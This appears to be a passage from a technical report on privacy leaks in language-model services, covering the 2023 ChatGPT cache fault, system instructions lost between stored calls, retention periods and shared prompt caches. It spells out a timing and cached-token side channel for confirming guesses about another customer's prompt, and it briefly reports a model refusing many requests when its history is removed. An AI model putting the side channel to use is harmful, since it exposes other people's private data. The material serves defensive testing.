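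This does little to limit the agent when the secret is a password or PIN, because ordinary software can sign in for it and report only whether the sign-in worked. It limits the agent more when the task requires some of the information. In MemJoin, removing the whole history ended all disclosure, but the model then refused all or part of the request in 53% of its answers, compared with 4% when it had the full history. The software therefore has to choose which records to give the model for each task. It also has to check those records together, because the date, the code and the directory entry in Dana's case would each pass a check on its own.

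For the budget, a program could add up the pay table and give the assistant only the total for each department. The assistant could then help the head of personnel without reading what Dana earns. But if the program also answered questions about averages, the colleague could still ask for one average that includes Dana and one that leaves her out. The program would have to refuse the second request, or refuse averages for groups that small.

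## State that a service stores between calls

The service behind a model can deliver the wrong person's record even if the operator controls what the model reads. Providers keep state, which is information that lasts from one call to the next, such as account details, conversation history and partly processed text. How a provider stores this state determines who can receive the data and whether a rule about the data arrives with it.

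### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, the open-source library that ChatGPT's server used to communicate with a data store called Redis. The server kept copies of user information in Redis to avoid checking its main database for every request.

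The library maintained a pool of connections to Redis that all requests shared. Normally, the server sent a request over one of these connections, collected the reply and returned the connection to the pool. With two invented users, the fault worked as follows:

1. Alice opens her account page, and the server sends a request for her details over a connection.
2. The server cancels the request before collecting the reply.
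3. The connection goes back into the pool with Alice's details still waiting in it.
4. Bob opens his own account page. The server picks the same connection for his request and collects the waiting reply, which is Alice's.

In most cases this caused an error, and the user had to try again. But if the leftover reply contained the type of data Bob's request expected, the server accepted it as valid and showed him Alice's details.

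At 1:00 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. Some users could see it on the subscription management page, and some confirmation emails went to the wrong people. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history.

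The 1.2% is the share of people whose details could have been visible. OpenAI believed that the number whose details someone else actually saw was extremely low. It did not give a comparable share for chat titles, and it could not rule out a few cases before 20 March.

The fault was in a library rather than the model, so better training or a stricter system prompt would not have prevented it. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The check matters because the existing software could detect a reply of the wrong type but not a well-formed reply containing another user's data. A similar fault in an agent's memory store could put one company's pay table into another company's conversation.

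### History that carries over without its instructions

A service can restore a conversation's data without the rules for handling it, even when every record reaches the right customer. When a developer sends the identifier of a stored OpenAI response, the next call includes the earlier messages and tool output. Anything the developer sent in the separate "instructions" field applies to only one call, and OpenAI warns that earlier instructions "will not be present in the context" of the next.

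According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Compact a response*, this makes it simple to swap one set of instructions for another. That helps if, for example, an assistant needs a formal tone for only one reply. It works poorly for a standing rule unless the software sends the rule every time.

Suppose the company decides that the salary rule is too important to leave in the chat, so its developer moves the rule into the instructions field. The developer sends the rule only once, assuming that the stored conversation will keep it.

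| Call | What the software sends | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The salary rule as instructions, and a request for help with the budget | The rule and the request |
| 2 | The pay table, which the model asked to open, and the identifier of response 1 | The request and the pay table |
| 3 | A question about Dana's pay, and the identifier of response 2 | The request, the pay table, the earlier replies and the question |

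The software delivers a tool's output in a new call, so the rule is already gone when the model receives the pay table. This happens without any compaction and in a conversation far too short for drift.

The company would have done better to leave the rule in the chat, where the stored history would have kept it. The developer put it in the instructions because those take priority over what the user types, but there it lasted for only one call. A quick test could easily miss the mistake, because the assistant would probably refuse if the developer sent the rule and asked for a salary in the same call.

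A better test uses two calls. In the first, the developer gives the instruction "if anyone asks for the code word, say heron" and asks about something else. In the second, the developer continues from the stored response and asks for the code word. The first call should not prompt the model to say the word, because the model could then repeat it from the history.

#### Two ways to keep the rule

The software can send the instructions again with every call. OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onwards process the instructions after the rest of the input, so these also serve as a reminder shortly before the model replies.

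Alternatively, the developer can put the rule in a developer message at the start of the conversation. OpenAI says such a message stays in the history when the next call continues from a stored response. This also costs less than repeating the instructions, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the text. OpenAI charges the full input price for repeated instructions. On GPT-6.2, it charges 1.25 times that price to store text for reuse and 0.05 times that price to read it again.

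Repeating a 2,000-token policy in the instructions for each of 30 calls would cost the same as 60,000 ordinary tokens. Putting it in a developer message would cost the same as 5,400 (2,000 × 1.25 + 29 × 2,000 × 0.05), if every later call reused the stored processing. For a one-sentence salary rule, the difference is too small to matter, and repeating the rule helps guard against drift and compaction.

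#### Other providers

Google's equivalent works like OpenAI's. Google's *Interactions API* explains that continuing from an earlier interaction preserves its inputs and outputs, but not its system instruction, tools or settings such as temperature, which the developer has to send again.

If the developer forgets the tools as well as the rule, the assistant can't open the pay table again. It can still repeat any salary it has already read, because that text is in the history.

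*Multi-Turn Conversations*, from the German company Aleph Alpha, describes an interface that does the opposite: a later call inherits the earlier instructions unless the developer replaces them. The interface uses the same two field names as OpenAI's, and developers can use it through OpenAI's own software library. A developer who moved a working assistant from Aleph Alpha to OpenAI could therefore lose the salary rule without changing the code that handles it, and nothing in OpenAI's documentation suggests that an error message would appear.

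Like shared memory, inheritance can also pass a permission to the wrong person. If the instructions for one call included "this user may see full salary figures", the next call would inherit that permission, even if it came from someone else. Sending the full instructions with every call avoids both problems, whichever provider the company uses.

#### How long the history stays

OpenAI stores responses for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Your data*, so an operator can't count on deletion on day 31. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *How long do previous messages in the previous response id last?*, a developer complained that old responses remained available well past 30 days. This is one user's report, but it is consistent with the minimum in OpenAI's current wording.

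Even if a developer turns off this storage, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, usually for up to 30 days, that may contain prompts and replies. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of those logs and turns off response storage. Zero Data Retention does not cover conversation objects, which OpenAI may still store until someone deletes them.

Google keeps paying customers' interactions for 55 days and other users' for one day. Paying customers can shorten this to 28, 14 or 7 days. For the salary assistant, seven days would leave enough time to finish most budgets, and the pay table would be gone from the stored conversation soon afterwards.

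### Prompt caches

A language model calculates intermediate values for each token it reads and uses them to read and write later tokens. A prompt cache stores these values temporarily. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse them and process only the new text, so the reply usually starts sooner.

A cache that speeds up replies can reveal what someone else sent. If two customers share it, one can send a guess at the other's text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker never sees the other customer's text and learns only whether the guess was right.

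#### The audit of 17 providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 to see which shared caches between customers. Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters, so that two prompts would not begin the same way by chance.

To measure uncached replies, they sent a new random prompt and timed the first token of the reply. To measure replies that might be cached, one account played the victim and sent a random prompt, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

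D = the maximum, over all times t, of H(t) − M(t)

H(t) is the share of possibly cached replies that arrived within time t, and M(t) is the same share for uncached replies. If 80% of possibly cached replies arrived within 60 milliseconds but only 5% of uncached replies did, the gap between H and M at 60 milliseconds would be 0.75. Without caching, the two distributions should be the same apart from chance. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising by accident, and they used an even stricter limit when they ran several tests on one provider.

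The tests first used a single account, then two users in the same organisation, and finally users in different organisations. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users for at least one model.

| Provider | Model | Times the victim sent the prompt | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.90 |
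| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1.00 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.84 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.71 |
| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.78 |

The third column gives the number of times the victim had to send the same prompt before the test detected sharing. The last column shows how well a single reply's timing separated the two kinds of request. Guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. Replicate's figure uses times that the provider reported.

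The high counts for Azure and OpenAI probably mean that several servers each kept their own cache. When Gu and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's model 25 times in a row, six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the other 19 took 76 to 280. The first fast reply came on the tenth attempt. An attacker would have had little chance of detecting a text that someone had sent only once.

Two of the affected interfaces served an embedding model, the kind that memory systems use to search notes. However, a typical note is too short to detect this way. In tests on three other interfaces, detection accuracy was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for much shorter ones.

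The audit could also miss caches. It found no difference in DeepSeek's reply times, even though DeepSeek's interface reported cached tokens. Those reports indicated that DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user, so although the timing test missed the cache, it did not miss a leak between users.

#### What an attacker could learn

Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt word by word, because the timing differences were too small and noisy to show whether one more token matched. The attacker also can't simply repeat a measurement, because sending a guess puts it in the cache.

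They considered a known template containing a private detail an easier target. Suppose the personnel department's software sends a standard 2,000-token pay review form as one message, ending with Dana's name and salary. Someone who knew the form and could send the same text could try every salary from 40,000 to 80,000 in steps of 1,000, which takes only 41 guesses.

A change in OpenAI's caching may make such guesses easier to check. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI by default reuses text only up to the end of a message or another marked point, so one wrong digit should prevent reuse of the whole form. OpenAI also reports the number of cached tokens with each reply, so an attacker could detect a match without timing the replies. The attacker would still need access to the same cache, and everything before the form, such as the system prompt, would have to match too.

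#### What the providers changed

Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's caches between organisations before the paper came out. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation.

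OpenAI now states that caches are not shared across organisations, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the same. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* describes a narrower boundary for Claude models on its service, with a separate cache for each project.

#### Sharing through a gateway

A provider can separate organisations correctly and still fail to separate people who reach it through the same intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this in late 2025 with OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many model providers. By default, OpenRouter signs in to a provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

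Fahey used a test much like the earlier audit's, with 250 pairs of requests in each setting, and also read the cached-token counts that some providers report. The table shows the evidence that one account's text was available to another.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | Customer's own credentials through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | None | Reported cache hit rate of 100% | None |
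| Fireworks | None | Faster replies (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | None |
| OpenAI | None | Reported cache hit rate of 4.8% | None |

Fireworks was one of the seven providers that shared caches in 2024, and the first column suggests it had since separated them. In the last column, requests still passed through OpenRouter but the sharing stopped, which shows that the gateway's shared credentials caused the problem.

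OpenAI's 4.8% is only about 12 requests, but random text of that length would not match by coincidence. Measuring response times alone would not have revealed the sharing at either OpenAI or Groq. When one account used Groq directly, cached replies took longer on average than uncached ones.

Fahey warns that attackers might reconstruct other customers' prompts. But the experiment tested only whether sharing occurred, and Gu and colleagues had failed to reconstruct prompts in practice, so the more realistic threat is that an attacker confirms a guess about a prompt. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey does not mention a fix.

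### Keeping customers' data apart

Any company that serves many customers through one provider account is in the same position as OpenRouter. The strongest remedy is to give each customer separate credentials, so that the provider's own boundary applies. Gu and colleagues similarly suggest that a company create separate organisations for groups of employees who should not see each other's information. The personnel department could have its own, though the company would then have another account to manage.

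Within a shared account, the company can label each customer's requests with a separate cache key. OpenAI recommends this and says it helps prevent people from testing guesses against one another's text. Fahey considered the keys only a partial remedy because they influenced which server handled a request but didn't create separate caches. OpenAI's current guide describes them as separating reuse between groups of requests, so they may now work better, but a company should test this before relying on it.

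A provider could also delay cached replies until they took as long as uncached ones. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save computing power, though customers would lose the extra speed. A delay wouldn't hide cache use if the interface reported how many tokens came from the cache.

Expiry limits how long a mistake can expose data. Anthropic's caches last five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher price, and each use renews them. OpenAI's newer models keep entries for at least 30 minutes, and the company sets a maximum of 24 hours. Developers can't clear OpenAI's cache themselves, so if they found a problem, they would have to wait for the entries to expire.

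#### Planting a marked value

A company can test whether its accounts are separate by planting a value in one and looking for it in another. A tester might add an invented employee to account A with a salary of 61,847, a figure unlikely to appear anywhere else. The tester then switches to account B, asks about that employee, searches the memory and files, and tries to continue account A's conversation using its identifier. None of these requests should return the figure. The tester also has to repeat them from account A, where they should succeed, because a search that finds nothing in either account may just be broken.

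Testing a prompt cache requires a different marker, because the planted text never appears in a reply. The tester can follow Fahey's method and send a few thousand random letters from account A, then send the first 95% of them with a new ending from account B and check the second request's timing and cached-token count. Each repetition needs new letters, because account B's request may also be cached.

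Finding a rare fault takes many test requests. Suppose a service returned the wrong customer's data once in every 10,000 requests. A tester who sent 1,000 requests would miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) and would need to send about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ordinary requests might never trigger a fault like ChatGPT's, which occurred only after a cancellation, so the tester should also cancel some requests halfway while the system is busy.

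The test should use the same route as real customers, including any gateway, because Fahey's direct tests found no sharing. The company should repeat the test after every change to the server, since a routine change set off the ChatGPT fault.
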